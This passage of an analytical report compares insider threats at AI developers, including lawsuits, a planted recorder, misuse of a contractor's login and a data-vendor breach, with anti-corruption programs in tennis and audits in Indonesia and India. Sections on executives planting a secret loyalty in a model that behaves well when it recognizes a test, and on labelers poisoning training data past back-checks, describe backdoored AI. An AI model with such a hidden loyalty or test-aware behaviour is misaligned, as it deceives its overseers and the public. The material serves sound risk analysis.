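Xuechen Li was closer to the top of his company. In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Li, whom it described as one of its first 20 or so engineers. Its complaint alleges that he copied confidential files about its Grok models shortly before resigning, after he had accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI stock. xAI says that it found the copying when reviewing its security logs, and that Li later admitted, in a meeting his lawyer attended, that he had taken files. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

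These are an employer's allegations in a civil lawsuit. If they are true, poverty did not motivate the theft, and nobody had to recruit the engineer to commit it, because an engineer who changes companies can expect a new employer to value what he knows.

### A recorder behind the television

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) names the suspect as Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi who had been an engineer at the company since July 2025. He had no authority to use the room. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that he had previously worked at Meta.

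The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. Cameras elsewhere had filmed Alfozan near the room about six times that month, so OpenAI installed one inside, which the FBI says filmed him checking behind the television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that he had also repeatedly searched for information about the company's meeting rooms and calendars, and that he left a bag containing a second recorder in another room. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had taken model weights, source code or customer data.

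Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting conversations, and he has pleaded not guilty. His motive is unclear. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors allege he had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought the tickets his wife and son used to leave the country. The Saudi consulate offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount. But The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge released him on a $1 million bond on November 24 and remarked that the government had "no spy story" at that point. 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026) reports that, according to his lawyer's motion, prosecutors had conceded that they had no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for the Saudi government. The trial is due to begin in January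 2027.

Whoever planted the recorder made little use of an engineer's special access. A cleaner could have planted it as easily and would have had a better reason to be in the room. The case therefore supports part of the worry about low-level insiders, although the person charged was probably well paid.

### A contractor's login and a vendor's secrets

The case that best fits the idea of a low-level insider began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws for general release, and offered it to about 50 organizations. A small group in a private online forum began using the model the same day. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's login, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).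 The case involved no theft of weights and no known payment.

The story comes from an unnamed source who gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The source said the group used Mythos regularly but avoided hacking tasks, reportedly to escape notice, and could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no indication that the activity had spread to its own systems. It is not clear whether the contractor's employee knowingly shared the login. The motive may have been no more than curiosity or a wish to impress friends.

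The more people who can use a model, the more likely one of them is to share access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a security executive who thought that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and that a leak was bound to happen. If 2,000 people can use a model and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing a login, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one will.

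Besides a login, the group needed the model's location, which it reportedly guessed using information stolen a few weeks earlier from Mercor, the data vendor. The Mercor breach began without a corrupt insider, when hackers published poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a popular program for connecting software to AI services, on March 27. The versions stayed online for about 40 minutes and collected passwords and other credentials from the machines that installed them, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

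Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected, while a gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, recorded interviews and identity documents (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*). The theft may have exposed the personal details of more than 40,000 people and the methods Mercor's clients used to select and label their training data. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but kept working with the company.

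A corrupt administrator at Mercor could have sold much the same material that the hackers took. The hackers didn't have to find, persuade or pay anyone, so a developer that worried only about bribery would have missed the threat. When hacking is easy, corrupters also have less reason to recruit insiders, which may partly explain why there are so few bribery cases.

But stolen personnel data makes recruitment easier. Someone who wanted to corrupt a lawyer or doctor working on AI training could look through a list of contractors instead of hanging around a hotel lobby, as Sargsyan did. Identity documents and videos of people's faces would also help someone impersonate a contractor who had already passed the vendor's checks.

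### A tally by seniority

The table orders the five insiders from the most junior to the most senior.

| Insider | Position | Likely pay | What the person took, used or damaged | How it came to light | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos contractor's employee | Outside worker | Unknown | Use of a restricted model | Press report | Reported, and partly corroborated |
| ByteDance intern | Lowest rank in the company | Low | Training runs | Failed experiments | Alleged, with a civil lawsuit |
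| Linwei Ding | Junior or mid-level engineer | High | Secrets about chips and software | A tip, then old logs | Convicted of theft, and appealing |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan | Engineer of undisclosed rank | High | Possibly conversations | Staff found the recorder | Charged, and pleaded not guilty |
| Xuechen Li | Early engineer with valuable stock | Very high | Confidential files | Review of logs | Alleged, with a civil lawsuit |

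None of the five was an executive, but none clearly combined low pay, low visibility and influence. The intern was junior and had influence, but he worked alongside the people he allegedly harmed. The contractor's employee was hardly visible to Anthropic, but may have earned a good salary. The other three were well paid. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the rank of the employee it fired over prediction markets, so that case can't go in the table.

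None of the five was a data labeler paid to alter a model's training. The closest comparison is the contractor mentioned earlier who sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose, apparently without outside encouragement. One documented bribe to a labeler would support the match-fixing analogy more than all five cases do.

### The people nobody caught

Five cases are too few to show which ranks are most corruptible. If a developer has 4,000 employees, 20 of them executives, and everyone is equally likely to end up in a public case, the chance that five cases include at least one executive is only 2.5 percent. The lack of executives in the table is therefore almost no evidence about their honesty.

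The absence of labelers from these cases is harder to explain by chance, because labelers are so numerous. If there were ten labelers for each employee, and everyone were equally likely to end up in a public case, the chance that none of five cases involved a labeler would be less than one in 100,000. Either labelers do much less harm than employees or their misconduct becomes public much less often.

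Both are plausible. Labelers have access to little worth stealing, and someone who corrupts one gains little. They are also difficult to catch. Suppose 100 labelers and eight engineers are dishonest, and each engineer has a 50 percent chance of being caught but each labeler has only a 0.5 percent chance. Investigators would catch about four engineers, and there is a 61 percent chance they would catch no labelers. Counting only the people caught would then suggest that all the dishonest insiders are engineers, even though dishonest labelers outnumber them by more than twelve to one.

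The way these cases came to light suggests that detection is this uneven. Ding and Li allegedly left records of copied files, Alfozan allegedly left an object, and the intern allegedly made experiments fail. A labeler who prefers the worse answer leaves only a bad rating, and the vendor may end the contract without asking why. Coinbase likewise dismissed the corrupt support agents in its theft one by one before it saw that they belonged to the same scheme.

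The law may add to the imbalance. Copying secret files is a crime with its own statute. According to Banerjee and Aarne, prosecutors would probably have to charge someone who tampers with a model under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, unless a foreign government was involved. As far as they know, no court has tested whether that law covers an employee who tampers with a model using legitimate access. A company that finds tampering might therefore prefer to dismiss the employee quietly rather than face an uncertain prosecution and bad publicity.

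Misconduct at the top is also likely to go unrecorded, because executives may control the people who would investigate it. Engineers' typical offense is copying files, which security software is designed to detect. The public record may therefore miss offenders at both ends of the hierarchy and overrepresent engineers.

### The case for watching executives

Banerjee and Aarne have another reason to scrutinize executives, besides their power to override security controls. They expect executives' temptation to abuse their position to be greatest when AI abilities jump suddenly. A chief executive who controlled the first model of a new kind could give it a secret loyalty, then use it to sway public opinion or government policy. As precedents, they cite the blood-testing company Theranos, the energy company Enron, and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. They argue that concentrated power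 without accountability created the risk in each case.

Automation could increase this advantage. As AI systems take over more of a developer's research, someone who wants to plant a secret loyalty may be able to tell those systems to do the technical work. Senior staff will probably keep unrestricted access to them for longest, and labelers have no such access.

This argument is right about influence. The roughly 60,000 conversations behind Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty would be too many for one labeler but easy for someone who can order a training run. But an outsider also has to consider the price of a bribe. The invented figures below assume that an executive has $50 million to lose, a help-desk worker $10,000 and a labeler $4,000. The chance of detection is 2 percent for the executive, who can override checks, and 10 percent for the others. The figures also assume that nobody has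 scruples, and they leave out any harm the outsider would suffer if exposed.

| Insider | Smallest acceptable bribe | Chance of changing the outcome | Corrupter's expected gain if the outcome is worth $1 million | Expected gain if it is worth $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | $1,020,000 | 60% | –$420,000 | $59 million |
| Help-desk worker | $1,100 | 5% | $48,900 | $5 million |
| Labeler | $440 | 0.01% | –$340 | $9,600 |

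With $1 million at stake, only the help-desk worker is worth bribing, but at $100 million the executive is by far the best choice, and an intelligence service could easily afford the bribe. So criminals and other small buyers should prefer junior people with particular access, while a state that wants to control a leading model has good reason to bribe someone more senior. The labeler is a poor choice in both cases unless one payment can buy many accounts.

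Junior staff are also attractive targets because there are so many of them. If one person in a hundred is desperate for money, a group of 20 executives has an 18 percent chance of including such a person, while a vendor with 30,000 contractors would have about 300. The corrupter still has to find one, but can wait for a contractor to complain online about an unpaid bill, and can try another if the first refuses.

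Junior people also attract less attention. Assistants, directors and journalists keep track of whom a chief executive meets, but a contractor can meet a stranger without anyone at the developer hearing of it. Approaching a contractor is also safer for the corrupter, since a contractor might ignore a strange message, while a failed approach to a well-known executive could start an investigation.

Nobody would need to corrupt the executive whom Banerjee and Aarne fear most, because the loyalty would serve the executive's own interests. The closest equivalent in sport is a club owner who orders the team to lose.

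Junior staff may still do the work. At Volkswagen, engineers wrote the software that recognized an emissions test and made the car run cleanly during it. A model with a secret loyalty would similarly behave well when it recognized a test. An executive who wanted a model to favor the company's owner could tell a junior engineer to add a batch of data and call it a product decision. Investigators who later checked who had added the data would find the engineer's name.

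## Which integrity programs have worked in sport?

An integrity program is a set of rules, checks, training and penalties meant to prevent corruption. It works if it reduces match-fixing. Nobody can count fixed matches directly, so sports bodies publish how many suspicious-betting alerts they receive and how many people they punish. Both figures can change while the amount of fixing stays the same.

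Betting alerts can fall more when fixers hide their bets better than when they fix fewer matches. Suppose people can bet on 60,000 matches a year and players fix 120 of them. If 60 percent of fixed matches and 0.1 percent of honest ones trigger an alert, there will be about 132 alerts. A program that halved the fixing would reduce the total to about 96. But if the fixing continued at the same rate and fixers spread their bets more carefully, so that only 20 percent of fixed matches triggered an alert, the total would fall to about 84.

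Punishments are no easier to interpret. The number of bans can rise because there are more fixers or because there are more investigators, and bans often come years after the offense. High conviction rates can also mislead. The Tennis Integrity Unit won 59 of its 62 prosecutions between 2009 and 2018, but Lewis and colleagues thought it had been too restrictive in deciding whom to charge.

Repeated anonymous surveys might measure progress better than betting alerts do, because a fixer can't influence them by splitting bets. In the 2018 review, 14.5 percent of players who responded had first-hand knowledge of fixing. If that share fell to 7 percent in a similar group some years later, it would be better evidence of progress than any fall in alerts.

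### How a bookmaker spots a suspect match

A bookmaker estimates the likely course of a match from the players' rankings and recent results, then updates the estimate during play. Suppose the favorite has a 20 percent chance of losing the second set, so a fair bet on that pays five times the stake. If bettors put a lot of money on that outcome, the bookmaker lowers the payout to limit its losses. Once the payout falls to twice the stake, bettors are behaving as if the chance were 50 percent. If nothing on court explains the change, the match deserves a closer look.

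The bookmaker then examines the accounts. New customers, unusually large stakes and many identical bets from one town add to the suspicion. In the Tunisian umpires' case, some of the winning accounts were two days old.

The next step is to look for an innocent explanation. ITIA's *Annual Review 2025* lists several, including badly set odds, well-informed bettors and a tired or injured player. For example, bets by someone who saw the favorite limping at practice could move the odds even if nobody had been bribed.

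Bookmakers that belong to the International Betting Integrity Association (IBIA) can also share alerts through its network. Data companies offer a similar service to sports bodies. Sportradar's Universal Fraud Detection System analyzes betting patterns worldwide. The International Tennis Federation (ITF) kept using the system when it extended its data contract with Sportradar in 2021, according to Sports Video Group's *Sportradar, ITF Ink New Extension on Official Data Partnership* (2021). Sportradar was therefore monitoring for corruption in betting markets that its data helped to create.

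If suspicion remains, the monitor reports the match to the sport. Most alerts from GLMS, the lotteries' own monitoring network, don't lead to a report. Affiverse's *Football stays top of the league for suspicious betting reports in Q3* describes a quarter in which GLMS raised 171 alerts before events started and two during play, but sent reports on only 23.

Tennis investigators get their alerts from the regulated betting industry, so a fixer who uses unregulated bookmakers may never trigger one. In more than half of the cases the ITIA proved in 2025, the corrupt behavior had set off no alert.

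Still, betting markets give sport an outside signal that AI training largely lacks. Bookmakers lose money to fixers, so they have a reason to complain, and they can see the corrupter's bets as well as the player's performance. Nobody takes bets on how a data labeler will rate two answers, so bribing the labeler doesn't change any betting odds. Prediction markets may expose someone who trades on a leaked launch date, but they are unlikely to react to poisoned training data.

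### From an alert to a ban

Investigators can use an alert to decide where to look, but an alert does not prove wrongdoing. *An introduction from Karen Moorhouse, CEO of the ITIA* reports that the agency fully investigated an alert about an early-round doubles match at Wimbledon and found no evidence of wrongdoing.

Investigators try to connect the bets to someone in the match. They can ask bookmakers who owns the accounts and whether those people know the player. Bookmakers' evidence contributed to several of the life bans in 2018, according to the Tennis Integrity Unit's *TIU Annual Review 2018*. Match footage can show whether the player lost the points the bets depended on and whether those losses looked plausible, though Lewis and colleagues found that the Unit had used footage too little.

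Phones often provide the strongest evidence, because messages can show the set, the price and who is paying. Players accept the sport's anti-corruption rules when they enter a tournament, and those rules require them to cooperate with investigators, since a guilty player could otherwise refuse. In 2019 the Chilean player Juan Carlos Saez received an eight-year ban for failing to cooperate and failing to report a corrupt approach. An Argentine player had received only five years, two of them suspended, for fixing a match.

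Investigators also look for payments, such as the transfers to Agustín Moyano. Witnesses can fill in the rest if they are willing to testify.

Police can search homes and seize phones without relying on a player's contract. The Unit supplied the information that started police operations in Belgium, France and Spain, then had to wait for the criminal cases to finish before bringing its own charges. This delay helps explain why sanctions kept rising after alerts fell. In January 2025, for example, the ITIA punished players for offenses from 2017 and 2018.

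Recent procedural changes have also made sanctions quicker. Since 2021, a player who admits guilt can accept a penalty without a hearing. The 2025 rules let ITIA issue a decision itself when the accused doesn't respond. Both changes can raise the number of sanctions even if fixing hasn't increased.

### The reform of 2009

Tennis's governing bodies had already tried to reform the sport. After a suspicious match in Poland in 2007, they ordered a review of the threat from corruption. In January 2009 they introduced a common anti-corruption code, an education program and the Tennis Integrity Unit, which began with three people.

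By the end of 2018, the Unit had won 59 prosecutions, and more than 25,000 players had completed the education program. Yet Lewis and colleagues judged the problem at the lower levels "very significant", and one of the Unit's own investigators described it as a "tsunami" at some events.

The Unit had missed obvious leads. It did not follow up on 45 matches that the earlier review had marked for further examination, or on material downloaded from the phone of a player in the Polish match. It also had no betting analyst. Lack of money doesn't fully explain these failures, since the governing bodies had given the Unit the funding it asked for.

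The sport had created a small enforcement unit, then greatly increased the opportunities for fixing by selling live scores from its lowest level. The prosecutions may still have prevented some fixing, but the reform as a whole didn't keep up with those opportunities.

Cricket had a similar setback. It created an anti-corruption unit in 2000, after South Africa's captain admitted taking money from bookmakers. Ten years later, an agent accepted £150,000 from undercover newspaper reporters and told them in advance when two Pakistani bowlers would deliver no-balls. A no-ball is an illegal delivery, another small act that one player can perform alone. The newspaper exposed the scheme before cricket's own investigators did.

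### What tennis adopted after 2018

Lewis and colleagues made 12 recommendations, which they regarded as a package because they thought no single measure would be enough.

To reduce the temptation and opportunity to fix matches, the Independent Review of Integrity in Tennis recommended that the International Tennis Federation stop supplying live scores from the smallest tournaments, those with $15,000 in prize money. It had first proposed including the $25,000 tournaments, but dropped this after consultation. It also recommended giving lower-ranked players better financial incentives and a realistic route upwards. To improve policing, it called for an independent integrity body with secure funding, its own betting experts and wider powers. It also recommended compulsory training, restrictions on who could approach players, faster hearings, published decisions and closer work with the police.

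Tennis adopted much of this. A new supervisory board, with five independent members out of nine, first met in 2019, and ITIA replaced the Unit in January 2021. The sport's integrity budget rose from $2.4 million in 2016 to $16.3 million in 2025, though the later figure also covers drug testing. ITIA hired its own lawyers and made training compulsory for players' agents and coaches as well as players and officials.

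The International Tennis Federation (ITF) restructured the lowest level of professional tennis as the World Tennis Tour in January 2019. That December it announced $8 million for measures such as access control, video recording and on-site integrity staff (ITF, 2019). It planned to phase out live scores from tournaments with $15,000 in prize money by the end of 2021. The security was partly meant to keep out people who collect scores unofficially, since bookmakers could use their scores in place of the official ones.

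People still bet on these tournaments, which produced 20 alerts in 2025 and another 10 in the first half of 2026. The ITF also sold its data and betting-streaming rights for 2025 to 2029 for considerably more money than before. In ITF (2023), the federation's chief executive called live scoring and streaming "essential to integrity", while Lewis and colleagues had blamed the sale of live scores for making corruption much worse. Both could be partly right, since live scores help monitors as well as fixers.

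### Did the reforms reduce fixing?

The table gives the sport's own counts through June 2026. The counts through 2025 come from the Tennis Integrity Unit for 2015 to 2018, its *Annual Review 2019*, ITIA's *Annual Review 2021*, KSL for 2022 and 2023, and ITIA for 2024 and 2025. The 2026 counts come from two quarterly updates, Moorhouse (2026) for January to March and Moorhouse for April to June.

| Year | Alerts | People sanctioned for corruption |
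|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 246 | Fewer than 21 |
| 2016 | 292 | Fewer than 21 |
| 2017 | 241 | Fewer than 21 |
| 2018 | 264 | 21 |
| 2019 | 138 | 26 |
| 2020 (Covid shutdown) | 77 | – |
| 2021 | 113 | 24 |
| 2022 | 109 | – |
| 2023 | 101 | 41 |
| 2024 | 95 | – |
| 2025 | 68 | 47 |
| January–June 2026 | 31 | 17 |

The official count of tennis alerts fell by 48 percent in 2019 alone. Bookmakers' own count showed a similar drop, from 178 to 101, according to Insider Sport's *IBIA integrity report reveals a drop in suspicious alerts in 2019* (2020). But the two counts are not independent, because bookmakers supply many of the alerts in the official one.

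There were 21 alerts in the first quarter of 2019, compared with 30 to 48 in the same quarter of the previous four years. The new supervisory board and the ITF's security spending cannot have caused that drop, because the board had not yet met and the ITF announced the spending only at the end of the year. The European arrests, the new tour structure and the first cuts to live scores came early enough to have contributed.

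David Lampitt of Sportradar made much the same point in SBC News' *Tennis alert drop off casts doubt on IRP data findings* (2019). He attributed the drop in alerts to the arrests and to his company's removal of high-risk matches from its coverage, and suggested that the review might have reached different conclusions a year later. A consultant for IBIA added that the review had paid too little attention to pricing mistakes, which are common with obscure players. If so, better pricing could have reduced alerts without reducing fixing. Both men represented businesses that profit from betting on tennis, but the timing supports the claim about the arrests.

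Fewer matches explain only part of the drop in alerts. From April to June 2019, the ITF's tour had 20 percent fewer matches than a year earlier, while alerts across the sport fell by 62 percent, according to the Tennis Integrity Unit's *TIU Briefing Note April June 2019* (2019). The ITF expected to offer up to 3,500 fewer matches for betting over the whole year. The review projected 8.1 alerts per 1,000 matches at the smallest men's tournaments, and at that rate, removing 3,500 matches would prevent about 28 alerts, compared with the actual drop of 126. Removing the riskiest matches first would have prevented more than 28, but probably not all 126.

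The longer trend differs by level.

| Level | Alerts in 2018 | Alerts in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's $15,000 and $25,000 tournaments | 163 | 28 | –83% |
| Women's ITF tournaments | 48 | 9 | –81% |
| Men's Challengers | 39 | 28 | –28% |
| Everything else | 14 | 3 | –79% |

The plan to end live scores did not cover Challenger tournaments, and alerts fell much less there than at the ITF's own tournaments. This fits the idea that restricting data reduces fixing, but the evidence is weak because the ITF's tournaments were also restructured, and fewer bets mean fewer chances for an alert. There is little sign that fixers moved up to Challengers in large numbers, since alerts fell there too.

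The decline may also have stopped. There were 31 alerts in the first half of 2026, up from 19 in the first half of 2025. The whole increase came from women's ITF tournaments, which went from none to 12. Numbers this small can change a lot by chance, and a single corrupt network could produce several alerts.

Monitors tend to attribute increases in alerts to better monitoring and decreases to deterrence. The Unit attributed the rise in 2018 largely to new reporting agreements with bookmakers, and the fall in 2019 partly to the deterrent effect of its sanctions. IBIA's *Football and tennis continue to dominate suspicious betting activity* (2026) reports that alerts across all sports rose by 29 percent in 2025, to 300, and attributes this to wider monitoring. Each explanation is plausible, but a monitor that interprets its figures this way will never find evidence of failure. The Unit did warn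 in 2019 that its other intelligence still showed frequent corruption, mainly at the lower levels.

Fixing at the lowest levels probably declined, and police action and fewer opportunities to bet probably contributed more than the later reforms. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison, and several changes happened at once, so it can't show how much any one of them achieved.

### Training, reporting duties and hotlines

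The published evidence on education consists mostly of attendance figures. ITIA counted more than 10,000 completions of its online course in 2025 and over 2,700 people reached through other sessions, but it does not report whether they became less likely to accept a bribe. The before-and-after comparison for 2009 to 2018 looks bad for education, though the spread of betting could have hidden a benefit. Training can at least prevent accidental offenses and make it harder for offenders to plead ignorance.

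Tennis players must report corrupt approaches, but the review's survey suggested that they seldom do. The Unit banned Federico Coria, an Argentine player, for eight months, six of them suspended, for failing to report an approach and not fully cooperating. We can't tell how many approaches players would report without the rule.

More reporting would be very useful against a corrupter who approaches many people. If each person has a 1 percent chance of reporting the approach, someone who approaches 50 people has a 61 percent chance of never being reported. If the chance of reporting is 5 percent, that falls to 8 percent. With more reporting, Grigor Sargsyan, who recruited more than 180 players, would have had to be much more selective.

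The International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA) launched a confidential messaging service called The Line in September 2025, after players said that inconvenience and fear of exposure discouraged reporting. It received 54 messages by the end of the year. Seven or eight of them (14 percent) reported corrupt approaches, and most of the others asked about drug-testing rules. Only eight people wrote anonymously, which may mean that players trust the service or that few had anything risky to report. The figures come from ITIA itself and don't show whether the service uncovered anything the agency would otherwise have missed.

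Undercover tests could measure reporting better. Lewis and colleagues suggested considering integrity testing, in which an investigator might pose as a corrupter and see who reports the approach. However, players might lose trust in an integrity body that tried to trap them. Comparing trained players with players still waiting for training would show whether education works.

Some checks can find violations without a prior report or alert. An internal audit by Tennis Australia found that two accredited guests of players had broken the betting rules. Both received small fines, and one also got a four-week suspension.

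### Life bans

A life ban makes it much harder for someone to fix matches again. This matters most for recruiters, because one person can corrupt many others. In October 2026 the ITIA banned the Serbian player Stefan Milićević for 24 years and fined him $70,000 for fixing six matches and recruiting other players into a corrupt network (*Tennis Player Stefan Milicevic Banned 24 Years Over Fixing*, 2026). Since 2022, tennis rules have also barred people serving corruption bans from any professional association with players, even away from tournaments. Otherwise a banned player could keep recruiting while working as a private coach.

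Bans have a direct benefit when they remove a known recruiter, but it is less certain that they deter other players. The evidence for deterrence is that alerts fell shortly after the Unit imposed eight life bans in 2018. The arrests and the changes to the tour happened at about the same time, so the effect of the bans can't be separated from theirs. A 33-year-old player who has never made money from tennis loses little from a life ban. A longer ban also adds little in the bribe calculation when the chance of getting caught is low.

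### Fewer bets, or more prize money

A sport can persuade bookmakers to drop or limit the size of bets that one person can decide. After prosecutors charged the two Cleveland pitchers in November 2025, Major League Baseball and its betting partners limited wagers on a single pitch to $200. At even odds, a fixer would need 25 winning bets of that size to recover a $5,000 bribe, and that many matching bets would be easier to notice. This argument rests on arithmetic, not on a measured effect. The fixer might move to an unregulated bookmaker or bribe someone to influence a bet with no limit.

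Tennis restricted the supply of scores, which can discourage betting on any part of a match. The comparison between Challengers and the ITF's tournaments gives this measure slightly better support than the other preventive measures.

The evidence that higher prize money reduces fixing is weaker. The ITF reports that women's prize money on its tour reached record highs in 2022 and 2023. If this had been a major cause of the decline, alerts might have fallen faster at women's tournaments than at men's, but they fell by almost the same percentage at both. This isn't a fair test, because men's earnings may also have risen and the tournaments weren't chosen at random.

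Restricting data sales can also make it harder to pay players more. The ITF earns much of its income from selling scores and spends a substantial part of it on lower-level tennis. Lewis and colleagues therefore asked the richer governing bodies to contribute more. Without that money, a sport that removes players' opportunity to sell a set might also cut their prize money, which would give them more reason to cheat.

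## Which anti-corruption measures have worked outside sport?

Tennis had no comparison group for its reforms. Economists in Indonesia and India tried anti-corruption measures on randomly chosen groups and compared those groups with the rest. They also measured corruption directly, by digging up roads and testing factory emissions, instead of counting alerts or convictions.

### Audits of village roads

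In 2003, hundreds of villages in Java were about to surface their dirt roads with government grants of about $8,800 each. Local officials could steal by billing for rock that never arrived or for labor that villagers had donated. Government auditors normally inspected about 4 percent of such projects. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages and selected 283 of them at random, in groups of neighboring villages. These 283 learned before construction that auditors would certainly inspect their projects. The auditors would also read out their findings at a public meeting.

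After the villages finished building, engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Olken combined this with local prices and wages to estimate what each road had actually cost, then compared that estimate with the village's accounts. Some material is lost even in honest construction, so the team built four short test roads to find out how much.

On average, 27.7 percent of the reported spending on the road was missing in villages without a guaranteed audit, compared with 19.2 percent in villages with one. The audits reduced missing spending by about 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the method of calculation, and Olken's overall estimate is 8. Villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for a visit, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors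 corrected.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found fault with 90 percent of the villages, but mostly for skipped procedures and missing receipts, which rarely prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, so a dishonest official could expect to escape punishment even if auditors inspected every project. The audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years, and Olken estimates that only about 6 percent of the money went missing in those villages.

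Officials may also have switched to a kind of favoritism that the auditors didn't examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. The hiring might have been a substitute for stealing, but officials worried about an audit might also have hired relatives they trusted to work hard.

Olken also tried having villagers do the monitoring. Hundreds of written invitations raised attendance at the meetings where officials explained their spending by about 40 percent, but had no clear effect on the total amount missing. Theft of wages fell, probably because workers came to defend their own pay, while nobody had as strong a reason to check how much rock was used. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, a later paper with the same main title, found that involving villagers reduced missing spending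 where no audit was due, but had no effect where one was. If people leave monitoring to the auditors once they know an audit is coming, a company that adds formal monitoring may get fewer reports from employees about their colleagues.

### Auditors who depended on the factories they audited

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the factory chooses and pays. Auditors could lose clients by reporting illegal pollution and gain them through a reputation for leniency. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying about 24,000. At that price, many auditors probably invented some of their readings.

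The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, they changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges back-checked a random fifth of the readings, which means that they measured the same pollutants again at the same place, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
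- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Back-checks at factories under the old system showed that auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The auditors also tended to choose numbers that would not attract attention. For airborne particles, they put 73 percent of factories at 75 to 100 percent of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19 percent in that range. They reported 7 percent of factories as over the limit, when 59 percent were.

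Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a pollution reading was within the legal limit. The factories also polluted less, and almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator punished them most severely.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported higher pollution at the factories covered by the new rules than at the others, so the same firm's honesty depended on who had hired it and whether anyone would check its work. This means the reform did not succeed just by selecting honest firms. It also didn't work by making auditors richer and so less tempted, because extra income would have affected a firm's work at every factory.

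Each change made up for a weakness in the others. Random assignment removed the reward for leniency, because the factory could no longer choose its auditor. The factory could still offer a bribe, but back-checks made it riskier for the auditor to accept. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and engineers check a fifth of all readings, the chance that they check none of the ten is 11 percent. The higher fee covered the cost of honest testing, but without back-checks an auditor could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing numbers.

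Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. But the pollution levels in auditors' reports jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had a separate effect. About 30 percent of factories submitted no report in a given year, though adjusting for this made little difference to the main result. Over a longer period, auditors might learn to collude with the people who check them.

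A similar conflict of interest can arise in AI. A data vendor that reviews its own labelers' work gets paid when the work passes, and an outside evaluator may want the developer to hire it again. Back-checks are harder to use on ratings than on pollution, though, because honest raters often disagree. Suppose two honest raters agree 70 percent of the time, and a corrupt rater reverses a tenth of their own judgments. The corrupt rater will agree with an honest back-checker 66 percent of the time. If the back-checker repeats only 25 judgments, an honest rater's agreement rate will typically vary by about nine points through chance, so a four-point difference will be too small to detect. Several thousand repeated judgments would make it clear, but few labelers produce that many. Back-checks would work better on a whole vendor's work, or on questions with a definite answer.

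### A port where someone rigged the random draw

Random assignment fails if an insider can control it. At Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, software was supposed to send each import declaration to a randomly chosen customs inspector. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) examined data from 2015 to 2018 and found that some brokers, who handle the paperwork for importers, got the same inspectors far more often than random assignment would produce. About 10 percent of declarations were assigned in breach of the rules.

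Those declarations had more signs of tax evasion than others, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and found less fraud. The researchers didn't observe any bribes, but they infer that brokers were paying staff in the customs IT department, or the port's manager, to send their declarations to a friendly inspector. They estimate that the scheme cost about 3 percent of the taxes collected at the port. The inspectors earned roughly 21 times the country's output per person, but only 6 percent of inspectors surveyed nationwide thought that anyone punished misconduct, so they had little fear of losing that salary.

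Customs managers suspended the head of IT and had an outside organization assign inspectors instead. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared but returned within a few months. IT staff had withheld 7.2 percent of all declarations from the outside organization, apparently by briefly switching off the function that sent them. Brokers' favorite inspectors received a disproportionate share of the withheld declarations.

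The evidence from Toamasina is weaker than a randomized experiment because it comes from one port and a comparison over time. But it is a clear example of a low-level insider with influence, since an IT worker who did not assess taxes could decide who assessed them. Someone who assigns tasks to raters or reviewers at a data vendor might have similar power.

Ranking the port's inspectors by revenue would have rewarded the most corrupt ones. They collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues because rigging the draw had brought them the most valuable cargo. According to the World Bank, officials eventually discovered the collusion while using more detailed data to monitor individual inspectors' performance almost in real time.

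### Moving people around

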